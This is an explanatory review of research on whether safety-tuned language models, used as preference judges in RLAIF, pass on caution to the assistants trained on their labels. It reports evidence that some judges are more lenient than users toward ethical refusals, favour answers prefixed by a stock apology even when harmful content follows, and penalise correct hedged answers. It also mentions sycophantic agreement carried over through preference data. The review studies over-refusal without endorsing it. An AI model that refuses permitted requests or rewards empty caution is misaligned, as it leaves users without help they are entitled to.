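# Do safety-tuned language models pass on their own caution when they label preferences?

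## How language models came to label preferences

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of chat assistants train their models on large collections of these labels. At first people supplied the labels, but since the end of 2022 other language models have supplied a growing share. The labeling model is usually a finished assistant whose developer has already trained it to decline some requests and attach warnings to others. It may therefore favor refusals and warnings more than users would, and a model trained on its labels may become more cautious. This is plausible, but only parts of it are well supported by evidence.

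Before any of this training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how a large model fresh from pretraining continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and scraps of calendar data. A model that has gone through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, gives the name and the dates of office and stops.

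Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best known of those stages. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a request, and a person marks the better one. The request, the winner and the loser form a preference pair. A reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for an answer, then learns from many thousands of these pairs. Training pushes the winner's number above the loser's until the reward model can score answers that nobody has labeled. The model in training, called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many current recipes drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO). With both methods, the policy learns from which answers won, without the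 labeler's reasons.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model marks the better answer instead of a person. This model is called the preference labeler or judge. RLAIF is attractive mostly because it is cheaper. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that a comparison by GPT-4 cost 6 cents at 2023 prices, against 67 cents for a human one. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

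Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and synthetic preference data has the reverse. When crowdworkers disagree about whether a warning is useful or tiresome, their labels partly cancel out. If a single model judge favors the warning, it repeats that bias across pairs, and collecting more labels from it doesn't reduce the bias.

### One label, step by step

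The labeler's prompt begins with an instruction that states the criterion, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Some worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the user's request and the two answers, marked A and B, and ends with an unfinished phrase such as "The answer is:".

In the original procedure the labeler does not have to write anything at this point. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can simply read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". The two rarely add up to one, because some probability falls on other tokens. Dividing by their sum fixes that:

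label for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the labeler gives "A" a probability of 0.42, "B" 0.28 and everything else the remaining 0.30. The label is then 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. This is a soft label, which keeps the strength of the preference; a hard label would record only that A was preferred. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, and suspected this was because the labeler's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

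A model's preference label can depend on the order in which it sees the two answers. Lee and colleagues showed labelers the same two summaries twice, swapping their positions the second time. The largest version of PaLM 2, Google's model family of the time, chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, which means that its choice in those cases depended on position and not on the text. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A summary that gets 0.60 when shown first and 0.50 when shown second has a final label of 0.55.

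The standard correction for position bias in AI judges is to show them each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. This works because swapping the order reverses the bias. A cautious judge's preference for warnings doesn't depend on the order, so averaging doesn't remove it.

A labeling model can also write out its reasoning before it chooses, which Lambert describes as the more common practice now. This makes its labels more extreme, because once the reasoning has reached "A", the model gives "A" a probability close to 100 percent. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, so that 98 percent became 60 percent. Without the clamp, the models they trained learned to give more extreme responses.

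### Who did the labeling in the first experiments

*Constitutional AI*, from Anthropic, introduced the term RLAIF. It replaced human labels for harmlessness with a "constitution", a short list of written principles. In the first stage of training, a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, answered requests designed to draw out harmful content, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to the principles. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a separate "feedback model" labeled each pair using one of sixteen principles, drawn at random. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons, 135,296 in all, and they trained one reward model on both sets.

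The feedback model had no safety training. The main version used a pretrained language model, guided by the principle and a handful of worked examples. The version with written reasoning used the helpful-only model because it wrote better chains of reasoning. The model trained for harmlessness only supplied the answers to be judged. Any caution in the labels therefore came from the principles, the examples and the pretraining text, so the field's founding experiment does not show a safety-tuned model passing on its own caution.

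The experiment was partly a response to a problem with human labels. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on such labels, had been evasive, and Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Several of the new principles discourage excessive caution. Under one, the labeler should pick the less harmful response but "avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The resulting models were almost never evasive, although with too much training they could fall back on stock reassurances. Human labelers can evidently teach caution too, so any claim that AI labelers teach more of it requires a comparison between the two.

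Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Lee and colleagues first circulated in 2023, compared human and AI labels on three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue). For each task, they trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels. The labeler was normally the largest PaLM 2 model and the policy the smallest. All the labelers were "instruction-tuned but not previously trained with RL", which rules out safety training by reinforcement learning. But the instruction-tuning examples may still have included refusals, so this labeler is less clearly free of safety tuning than Anthropic's pretrained one.

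With the best prompts, the labeler agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful-dialogue pairs and 72% of harmless-dialogue pairs. Human annotators agree with one another about as often on summaries. But agreement rates do not show whether the labeler tended to prefer the more cautious response when it disagreed with people, which is the main concern here.

The prompt for harmless dialogue tells the labeler to choose the *more harmful* response, so training has to treat the chosen response as the worse one. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the user wants to know how to embezzle money. One response describes false accounting and bribery, and the other avoids the question by asking for more explanation. The example marks the first response as more harmful, which makes the evasive one preferred. Even a labeler with no leanings of its own would favour evasion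 here, because the criterion includes nothing that counts against it.

In two of the paper's variations, the labeler is similar to the policy. In one, a labeler of the same size as the policy labeled the summarization data. In the other, called direct RLAIF, the labeler scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. For helpful dialogue, that labeler was the same checkpoint from which the policy started. A model can thus judge answers in its own training, which matters when asking whether caution grows over several rounds.

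### Which models label now

Recipes published since then mostly use fully trained assistants to label preferences. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method of post-training. Several groups have released models built specifically for judging, but few documented recipes use them. Lambert thinks most developers don't need one because the leading general models are already trained extensively for this task.

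The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, provides the clearest documentation. GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, was the only judge for the institute's Tülu 3 preference data, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). For the newer Olmo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those written by 23 open models. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are commercial assistants that OpenAI trained to decline harmful requests, so they are the kind of labeler the hypothesis is about, unlike the labelers in the two founding papers.

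One reason for the change is that raw pretrained models make poor judges. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that a base model could not judge against written criteria at the sizes it examined. Anthropic's pretrained labeler succeeded, perhaps because it had the simpler task of choosing between A and B and was given worked examples.

Judges are also used to train other judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), smaller models learn to reproduce the verdicts of a "gold-standard" judge and then provide the training signal for policies. A leaning in the first judge could pass to the smaller judges and then to the assistants they are used to train.

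Another 125,000 Olmo 3 pairs were labelled without a judge, using delta learning, a method that marks a stronger model's answer as the winner and a weaker model's answer as the loser. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developer's report, the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that training on such pairs, built from small models, matched training on the judged Tülu 3 data in average performance. Preference data can still pass on habits when there is no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users, and found a higher rate after training on the delta pairs alone than after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. If the stronger model happens to warn more than the weaker one, these pairs could teach warnings in the same way.

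Lambert notes that the large companies' practices are opaque and that many of them treat human data as a major advantage. Nvidia's published recipes mix human data with data from language models.

The instructions to these judges leave them considerable discretion. A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. It tells the judge not to be influenced by the order or length of the responses or by the assistants' names. It doesn't mention refusals or warnings, so how the judge ranks a refusal against an attempted answer depends on its training. Some newer methods replace the general prompt with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request. A rubric leaves the judge less discretion, but it can also introduce caution. One rubric-writing prompt for science questions, which Lambert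 reproduces, lists "safety checks" among the essentials whose omission invalidates an answer.

A model's taste has the least influence on its judgments when a question has a correct answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same version of GPT-4o to grade factual answers during training. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, so a refusal is scored the same as a mistake. Results about preference labels do not automatically apply to this kind of grading.

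### Kinds of cautious wording

"Caution" covers several things that a judge might treat differently.

A refusal is a response that declines the request. The evasive Anthropic assistant had a stock refusal, "I can't answer that". In an ethical refusal, the model cites harm, law or morality ("I won't help you get into your neighbour's wifi, since that invades their privacy"). In a technical refusal, it says it lacks the data or ability ("I have no access to today's share prices"). Over-refusal is refusing a request that is in fact harmless.

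A disclaimer is a warning or stated limitation attached to an answer that still attempts the task. For example, Lambert reproduces a page of sleep advice that ends with a suggestion to talk to a clinician if the problem persists.

A hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim, as in "I think the bridge opened in 1932." Some hedges simply report uncertainty, and removing them would make the answer worse.

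Moralizing means passing judgment on a request or the person who made it. In an example from *Constitutional AI*, a model asked how to steal from a grocery store ends the third rewrite of its answer with "Please do not commit a crime."

Real answers mix these behaviors. That same rewrite declines the request, moralizes, and usefully points the user to food banks. A judge may score it highly for any of the three, and researchers can't tell which if they classify the whole answer as "cautious".

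### Four claims in one hypothesis

Lee and colleagues warned that the biases of off-the-shelf models could pass into the preferences they generate, and that policies trained on those preferences could amplify them. The worry that safety-tuned models pass on their caution is a special case of this warning. It combines four claims, each of which could be true while the next one is false. There is some reason to expect this, because Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that post-training made two model families write more predictable stories but barely changed how strongly they preferred predictable stories when judging.

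1. Judges favour caution. This needs a reference group, since nobody has a neutral measure of how much caution is right. A judge's bias toward caution is the amount by which it favours cautious answers more than that group does, and the group might be ordinary users or expert raters. The choice matters: a judge could match the crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers at Anthropic and still be far more cautious than users. The test is to have both rate the same answers.

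2. They do so because of their own safety training. The labeling prompt, the human preferences that judges learned from and the pretraining text are all rival explanations. Comparing a pretrained model with its finished version does not settle it, because, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* points out, post-training also creates the ability to judge in the first place. A better comparison would set a helpful-only model against a safety-tuned one that is otherwise the same.

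3. The preference reaches the policy. A biased judge does little harm if both answers in nearly every pair attempt the task, or if human labels outweigh its own. To test this, one would train two policies on the same pairs, labeled by a more and a less cautious judge, and count how often each declines or warns on requests that played no part in the training.

4. It grows over rounds. Suppose the trained policy becomes the next judge, or helps to train it. Its caution could settle at the level of the first judge, or fade as other data comes in. The hypothesis in its strong form requires each new judge to be more cautious than the last, and a single round of training, however carefully measured, cannot establish that.

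## How AI judges score refusals compared with human users

Testing whether AI judges favour caution more than people do requires both to rate the same answers, including enough refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) makes this comparison using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or call a tie. Answers that declined on ethical grounds won 8% of the time with users and 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge. These percentages are not quite comparable, because users call many more ties than GPT-4o does, but a gap remains after adjusting for this.

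### How users vote on refusals

Chatbot Arena collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Users can type whatever they like, so the data include both harmless and harmful requests. The operators use an OpenAI moderation tool to flag conversations with unsafe content.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how users reacted to refusals before examining AI judges. Of 57,477 conversation pairs, the study kept the 49,938 in which the user had sent only one message, so that each vote was on the model's first answer, before the user could push back on a refusal.

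That leaves almost 100,000 answers, far too many to label by hand. Pasch labeled 3,500 and used them to train RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text, to label the rest. The classifier has five categories: ordinary answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical disclaimers. For example, answering "How do I hack a computer?" with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" is an ethical refusal. An answer that gives both an ethical and a technical reason counts as ethical.

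Refusals are rare in this data. The classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals (2.7% of answers) and 3,202 technical ones (3.2%), while 87% of answers were ordinary. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons and lost 33%. Technical refusals won 16% and lost 46%, and ethical refusals won 8% and lost 51%. When the competing answer was ordinary, technical refusals won only 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

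One person did all the hand labeling, and the classifier matched that person's labels on 88% of the examples held back for testing. Pasch also had GPT-4-turbo label the same 3,500 answers. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a review of 50 disagreements, the human label was judged correct in 49. Labeling mistakes affect a comparison between users and judges less, because the same labels apply to both. Random mistakes would mostly make different kinds of refusal look more similar than they are.

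### The verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3

For the later study, Pasch had the Arena answers judged by GPT-4o, which also labeled the Tülu 3 preference data, and by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The judging prompt follows the format of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the widely copied MT-Bench prompt.

The table gives the outcomes for ethical refusals, then the results of a regression that compares each kind of refusal with ordinary answers. An effect of −0.322 means that an ethical refusal wins 32.2 percentage points less often than an ordinary answer when users judge. The last column is the effect for ethical refusals minus the effect for technical refusals.

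| Who judges | Ethical refusals: won / tied / lost | Effect on winning, ethical refusal | Effect on winning, technical refusal | Ethical minus technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 41% / 51% | −0.322 | −0.200 | −0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 19% / 50% | −0.115 | −0.198 | +0.083 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 15% / 58% | −0.232 | −0.294 | +0.062 |

Both judges are easier on ethical refusals than users are. Pasch calls this moderation bias.

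All the same, both judges still rank refusals of either kind below ordinary answers on average. A policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on answers like these would probably still learn to refuse less. It would just get a weaker push in that direction than it would from users' votes. This is a more modest finding than "judges reward refusals", which is how one might remember it. (An average can of course hide a subset of requests on which the judge does prefer the refusal.)

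GPT-4o is more lenient than users only toward refusals on ethical grounds. Its penalty for technical refusals is almost the same as the users', 19.8 points against 20.0. If it were lenient simply because a judge, unlike a user, doesn't need the answer, we would expect it to be lenient toward technical refusals too.

Users penalise ethical refusals 12.2 points more than technical ones, while GPT-4o penalises ethical refusals 8.3 points less than technical ones, a difference of 20.5 points.

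The estimate of Llama 3's bias toward caution depends on whether technical refusals are used as a baseline. Its penalty for ethical refusals is 9.0 points smaller than users', but its penalty for technical refusals is 9.4 points larger, so the bias relative to technical refusals is 18.4 points. The larger figure is right if Llama 3 penalizes refusals in general more than users do, but reduces the penalty when the reason is ethical. If the extra penalty is specific to technical refusals, the smaller figure is closer to its bias toward caution. The regression doesn't show which explanation is correct.

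Pasch found no comparable gap between judges and users for disclaimers.

### Ties, and the requests behind the refusals

Users called a tie on 41% of the comparisons that involved an ethical refusal, GPT-4o on 19% and Llama 3 on 15%. Refusals lost 50% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 51% when users did, so in the totals, the extra wins GPT-4o gave refusals came almost entirely from ties.

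One way to adjust for ties is to drop them, in which case ethical refusals win 14% of comparisons judged by users, 38% of those judged by GPT-4o and 32% of those judged by Llama 3. Another is to count each tie as half a win, which gives scores of 28.5%, 40.5% and 34.5%. The gap between GPT-4o and users is then 12 points, about half the gap in raw win rates, and the gap between Llama 3 and users is 6 points. Both models score ethical refusals higher than users do under either method, but the size of the bias depends a good deal on how one interprets a tie.

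Some of those ties probably come from pairs in which both models refused, since users have little reason to choose between two refusals. A judge that rarely calls ties will pick one anyway, giving a refusal a win that doesn't reflect the judge's view of refusals. The comparison with technical refusals is some evidence that these forced choices don't fully explain GPT-4o's leniency on ethical refusals. Users tied on 39% of technical refusals, about as often as on ethical ones, yet GPT-4o doesn't look lenient on technical refusals. A better test would use only pairs of an ethical refusal and an ordinary answer, for which the users' figure is 4%.

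Another difficulty is that ethical and technical refusals follow different requests. People get technical refusals when they ask for live prices and ethical ones when they ask how to break into a computer. "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" states no ethical reason, but it counts as an ethical refusal because of the question it answers. So subtracting one effect from the other doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving an ethical reason. GPT-4o may be responding to the harmfulness of the request, and might have been just as lenient toward a technical excuse for not answering it. A study could separate the two by showing the judge an ethical refusal and a technical refusal of the same request, each against the same ordinary answer.

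### Whether the users are right

If the gap arises because the requests are harmful, the judge may be right. A person who wants instructions for hacking a computer will tend to vote against a refusal, but few developers would want to correct a judge that prefers it. The user has a better case when a model refuses to write dark humour or to help with cheating in a video game. Pasch notes that models can refuse such a request without the moderation tool flagging the request. The judges' averages combine both situations. Users seem to distinguish them, since they rated refusals more favourably when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content. They also gave better ratings to refusals that were detailed and fitted the request.

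Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, and notes that refusals can protect minors or meet a platform's legal duties. Pasch also makes no causal claim. The results are compatible with safety training as the source of the gap, but the study didn't test that explanation.

There are other reasons to doubt user satisfaction as a standard. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people in an experiment were more satisfied with made-up answers (hallucinations) than with refusals. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that people who write toxic messages tend to rate toxic answers higher. A judge that agreed perfectly with these users would be a poor labeler for harmlessness.

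A vote against a refusal may also overstate how much the refusal matters to the person voting. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch's earlier study relies on votes and makes no causal adjustment. Kireyev instead measures whether users send another message after a refusal. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users continued in each case, using chat logs from 15 models. Thirteen combinations of model and log set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

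Users may keep writing even when they are dissatisfied, though. For one deployment of GPT-3.5, the estimate was positive but very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes the positive result to persistent users who retried refused requests.

Refusals seem to affect which models people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a model of user choice to Arena votes and concluded that the stricter moderation of proprietary models lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. If GPT-4o voted instead of users, the weaker models would presumably lose some of this advantage.

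Other groups of users may mind refusals less than Arena users do. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that refusing did little to separate the answers people chose from those they rejected in the human preference data it analyses. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) finds a small effect even in Arena votes. It scores how closely a trait is associated with winning on a scale from −1 to 1. In 10,000 English conversations from mid-2024, refusing scored −0.05, an avoidant tone −0.07 and verbosity +0.16. The refusal score is bound to be small because the measure shrinks when few pairs differ in the trait, so it is compatible with the heavy penalty Pasch found on the few answers that do refuse.

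Findeis and colleagues also compared GPT-4-Turbo with expert and non-expert human raters on the same 10,000 conversations. The raters differed most on length, formatting and formality. On each of these, GPT-4-Turbo had the same preference as the human raters, at least as strongly. By contrast, Pasch's judges penalize ethical refusals less than users do. If judges generally exaggerate human preferences, that tendency can't explain moderation bias and would, if anything, reduce it.

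### Reward models and stated motives

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available data for separating harmless requests from harmful ones. The study gave each of 45 innocent-looking requests two possible motives. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book, or might want to rework them to offend particular groups. Human annotators checked that the motives read as intended.

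GPT-4o wrote five answers to each request. A direct refusal only declines, an explained refusal also gives the reason, and a redirection declines but offers something related. Partial compliance looks cooperative but is deliberately vague, and doesn't tell the user that it leaves anything out. Full compliance answers the request.

For 20 of these requests, 480 people in the United States read answers while playing someone with the stated motive. They liked full compliance best, whatever the motive. On a seven-point satisfaction scale, partial compliance scored 1.4 points below full compliance, explained refusals and redirections about 2.7 below, and direct refusals 3.5 below. Participants were only acting out any malicious motives, and the researchers had screened every answer for harmful content, so participants risked nothing by preferring compliance.

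Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models score the same kinds of answers, and had GPT-4o judge them on a scale from −3 to 3. Reward models' scores can be used directly in training, without a written instruction defining what counts as better. The test set included the 45 innocent-looking requests and 440 more from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but may be acceptable in context. Each scorer was given every request with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one. Reward models use different numerical scales, so the researchers standardised each model's scores before comparing them.

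AI judges often gave partial compliance, the refusal strategy people liked best, the lowest score of the four strategies. Several judges ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that training signals push models away from the refusals users prefer. This may partly explain why the nine chat models they tested seldom used partial compliance.

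It is less clear that the low scores reflect caution. Partial compliance is more forthcoming than a refusal, but it is also evasive by design. A judge that scores it below an honest refusal may be penalizing vagueness, which is reasonable. A low score for full compliance with a harmless request would be a clearer sign of excessive caution.

The results count against the hypothesis on that question. Most reward models favoured full or partial compliance when the innocent-looking requests came with a benign motive, but switched to direct and explained refusals when the same words came with a malicious one. They therefore seem able to tell the two situations apart and to reward an answer when the purpose is plainly harmless. This doesn't contradict Pasch, because Arena users seldom have reason to explain their purpose, and a judge that has to guess might be more cautious. But the results make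 a general preference for refusing less likely, and they suggest looking for the bias in ambiguous and sensitive requests.

The five reward models also differed in how cautious they were. On the harmful-looking CASE-Bench requests, two of them, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 2.5 series, ranked full compliance first even when the motive was malicious, while others ranked it lower. Training on scores from either of those two would be more likely to produce a model that complies too readily than one that refuses too much.

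GPT-4o's judgments in this study need careful interpretation because it also wrote the answers. A general preference for its own writing couldn't explain why it ranked one answer above another, since it wrote all five. But it wrote them under instruction, and the partial answers in particular reflect its interpretation of a strategy that models rarely use unprompted. Scores for such answers may not apply to refusals that models produce on their own. The five reward models provide judgments from models other than GPT-4o, but they scored the same answers.

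### Newer models and newer votes

Both of Pasch's judges date from 2024. No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with judges from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the bias in current labelers is unknown. It could have shrunk if developers trained newer models to refuse less often, or grown if they strengthened safety training.

Recent models still refuse requests on ethical grounds. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models complied fully or in part 21% of the time, and most of them justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds. The paper separates these refusals from ones that cite the model's own rules, such as "my guidelines don't allow this", and from ones that give no reason. Pasch's ethical category can include all three. Researchers could use the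 finer categories to test whether judges are lenient toward moral reasons in particular or toward any refusal of a risky request.

A new study could use existing votes from human users. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, which the Arena collected between April and July 2025. Users could mark both answers as unsatisfactory instead of calling a tie. If the new study gave its AI judges the same option, it could count the pairs in which neither the users nor the judges liked either answer, without having to guess what ties mean.

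## How judges treat apologies, disclaimers and expressions of doubt

A refusal differs from a full answer in length, tone and content, so researchers can't tell from votes on real answers which of these a judge is responding to. To isolate the wording, they add a cautious phrase to an otherwise unchanged answer and check whether the verdict changes. In these experiments, most judges favour answers with an added apology when asked which answer is safer, and most mark down answers with an added expression of doubt when asked which is correct.

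### An apology in front of an unchanged answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Chat models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B generated the answers, which were grouped into 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material.

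The researchers then added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer. In their example, the user asks for ten tweets saying that chemtrails are real, and the altered answer supplies them after this sentence. The added sentence is therefore a stock refusal that the rest of the answer contradicts.

They used the altered answers in two tests. In one, tie detection, the judge compares an answer with a copy that differs only in the apology. The correct verdict is a tie, because both versions contain the same harmful material. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the apologetic version wins minus the percentage it loses. A score of 46 could come from 46% wins and 54% ties, or from 73% wins and 27% losses. A judge that picks each version equally often scores 0, as does one that always calls a tie.

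In the winrate shift test, the judge compares answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They repeated this with the other model and averaged the two changes. In both tests, they showed the judge each pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology over an identical answer | Change in a model's win rate when its answers apologise |
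|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy, most by a wide margin. The effect is much smaller when the two answers come from different models, with a largest shift of 15 points.

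The two columns differ so much because even a slight preference can decide almost every case when a judge compares an answer with a copy that differs only in the apology. When the answers differ in substance, the same preference changes the verdict only on close pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's 97 therefore shows that its preference is consistent, and the 15 is a better guide to how much the preference matters. Training pairs can fall anywhere between these cases, since two answers sampled from one policy may be nearly the same, while answers from different models seldom are.

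Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is that chat models usually apologise when they refuse, so judges have learned to associate apologies with safety and rely on that association instead of assessing the content. This fits the results but doesn't explain all of them. They also tested a closing offer to help with something else, which often follows a refusal too, but it had little effect on most judges, with net preferences between −17 and 10. Either judges associate the offer less strongly with safety, or they favour something about the apology itself.

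A judge's overall agreement with people was a poor predictor of its behaviour on this test. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on 68% of the original pairs and Command R Plus on only 62%, yet the apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus's choices.

These numbers do not necessarily show a general preference for apologies, mainly because the judges had to choose the *safer* answer. A judge might favour an apology on that question and still count it against an answer when choosing the better one. The result applies most directly to harmlessness labels, for which developers ask a similar question, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI*.

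The prompt may also have encouraged caution. Both of its worked examples were about "global elites" controlling populations. In one, the winning answer calls population control unethical, and the stated reason it wins is that it denounces the practice unambiguously. A judge could infer that safe answers express disapproval. The other example should have had the opposite effect, since it marks two differently worded versions of the same answer as a tie.

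The study has no human baseline for the apology either. People labeled the original pairs but did not compare an answer with its apologetic copy. The assumption that the two are equally safe is reasonable, though one could argue that even a contradictory refusal signals to the reader that the content is objectionable. The experiment therefore shows that the wording sways judges, but not that it sways them more than it would sway people.

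All the judges are models from 2024 or earlier. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work at Cohere, which makes both Command R models, so it would be useful for an outside group to replicate the finding that Command R Plus is the most robust judge. But they also reported that the smaller Command R penalised the apology heavily and was one of the worst judges at recognising identical answers.

### Disclaimers earn no consistent reward

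Under the definitions used so far, an answer that says it can't respond but then does is closer to a disclaimer than a refusal. If judges favored any sign of caution, they should also favor ordinary disclaimers, such as "I'm not a medical professional, but here's some general advice".

Pasch's comparison of judges with Chatbot Arena users, which found judges more lenient than users toward ethical refusals, also covers disclaimers. The regression again compares each kind with ordinary answers:

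| Who judges | Effect on winning, ethical disclaimer | Effect on winning, technical disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −0.063 | −0.090 |
| GPT-4o | −0.049 | −0.056 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.106 | −0.124 |

Users and both judges penalise both kinds. On ethical disclaimers, GPT-4o is 1.4 percentage points more lenient than users, a difference smaller than the standard error of either estimate (about 2 points). Llama 3 is 4.3 points harsher than users. These results don't show either model rewarding moral concern as such.

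GPT-4o's gap with users is a little clearer for technical disclaimers, which it judges 3.4 points more leniently than they do. Llama 3 judges them 3.4 points more harshly than users. Among refusals, GPT-4o was more lenient only toward ethical ones, so its pattern for disclaimers is nearly the reverse.

The regression holds length constant, but disclaimers make answers longer. Longer answers win more often with users and with both judges, so the added length may offset what an answer loses from the disclaimer. In the raw figures, answers with ethical disclaimers win 38% of comparisons with users and 46% with GPT-4o, against 36% and 46% for ordinary answers. A policy trained on GPT-4o's labels would learn from the raw verdicts, so these data give little reason to expect it to add or drop ethical disclaimers.

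The data include only 1,235 ethical disclaimers, which, like refusals, tend to follow particular kinds of request. An experiment that adds a disclaimer to a fixed answer would therefore isolate its effect more cleanly than Pasch's figures can. Still, a preference as large as GPT-4o's 20-point leniency toward ethical refusals would probably have shown up in those figures.

### Judges mark down expressions of doubt

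Hedges are a different form of caution because they concern whether a claim is true, not whether a request is acceptable. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers to which GPT-4o had added common phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure, but") or certainty ("very confidently"). People then edited the answers so the phrases read naturally. The facts in each answer stayed the same.

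The first task used 2,000 responses to trivia and search questions, written by GPT-4 and the chatbot New Bing. The judge saw a reference answer and had to say whether the response was correct. In the second task, the judge had to pick the correct response to an instruction from each of 823 pairs, which contained one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows the judges' accuracy on correct GPT-4 responses in the first task and on pairs in the second, with and without a hedge in the correct response.

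| Judge | Correct single answers, plain → hedged | Pairs, plain → correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

Nearly every figure falls when the answers are hedged. GPT-4o rejected almost a fifth of the correct GPT-4 answers that it had accepted without the hedge, even though it had the reference answer. The drop was smaller for New Bing's answers, from 88.9% to 82.3%. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge to accept more of the GPT-4 answers when they were hedged, but it still penalised hedges when choosing between two answers.

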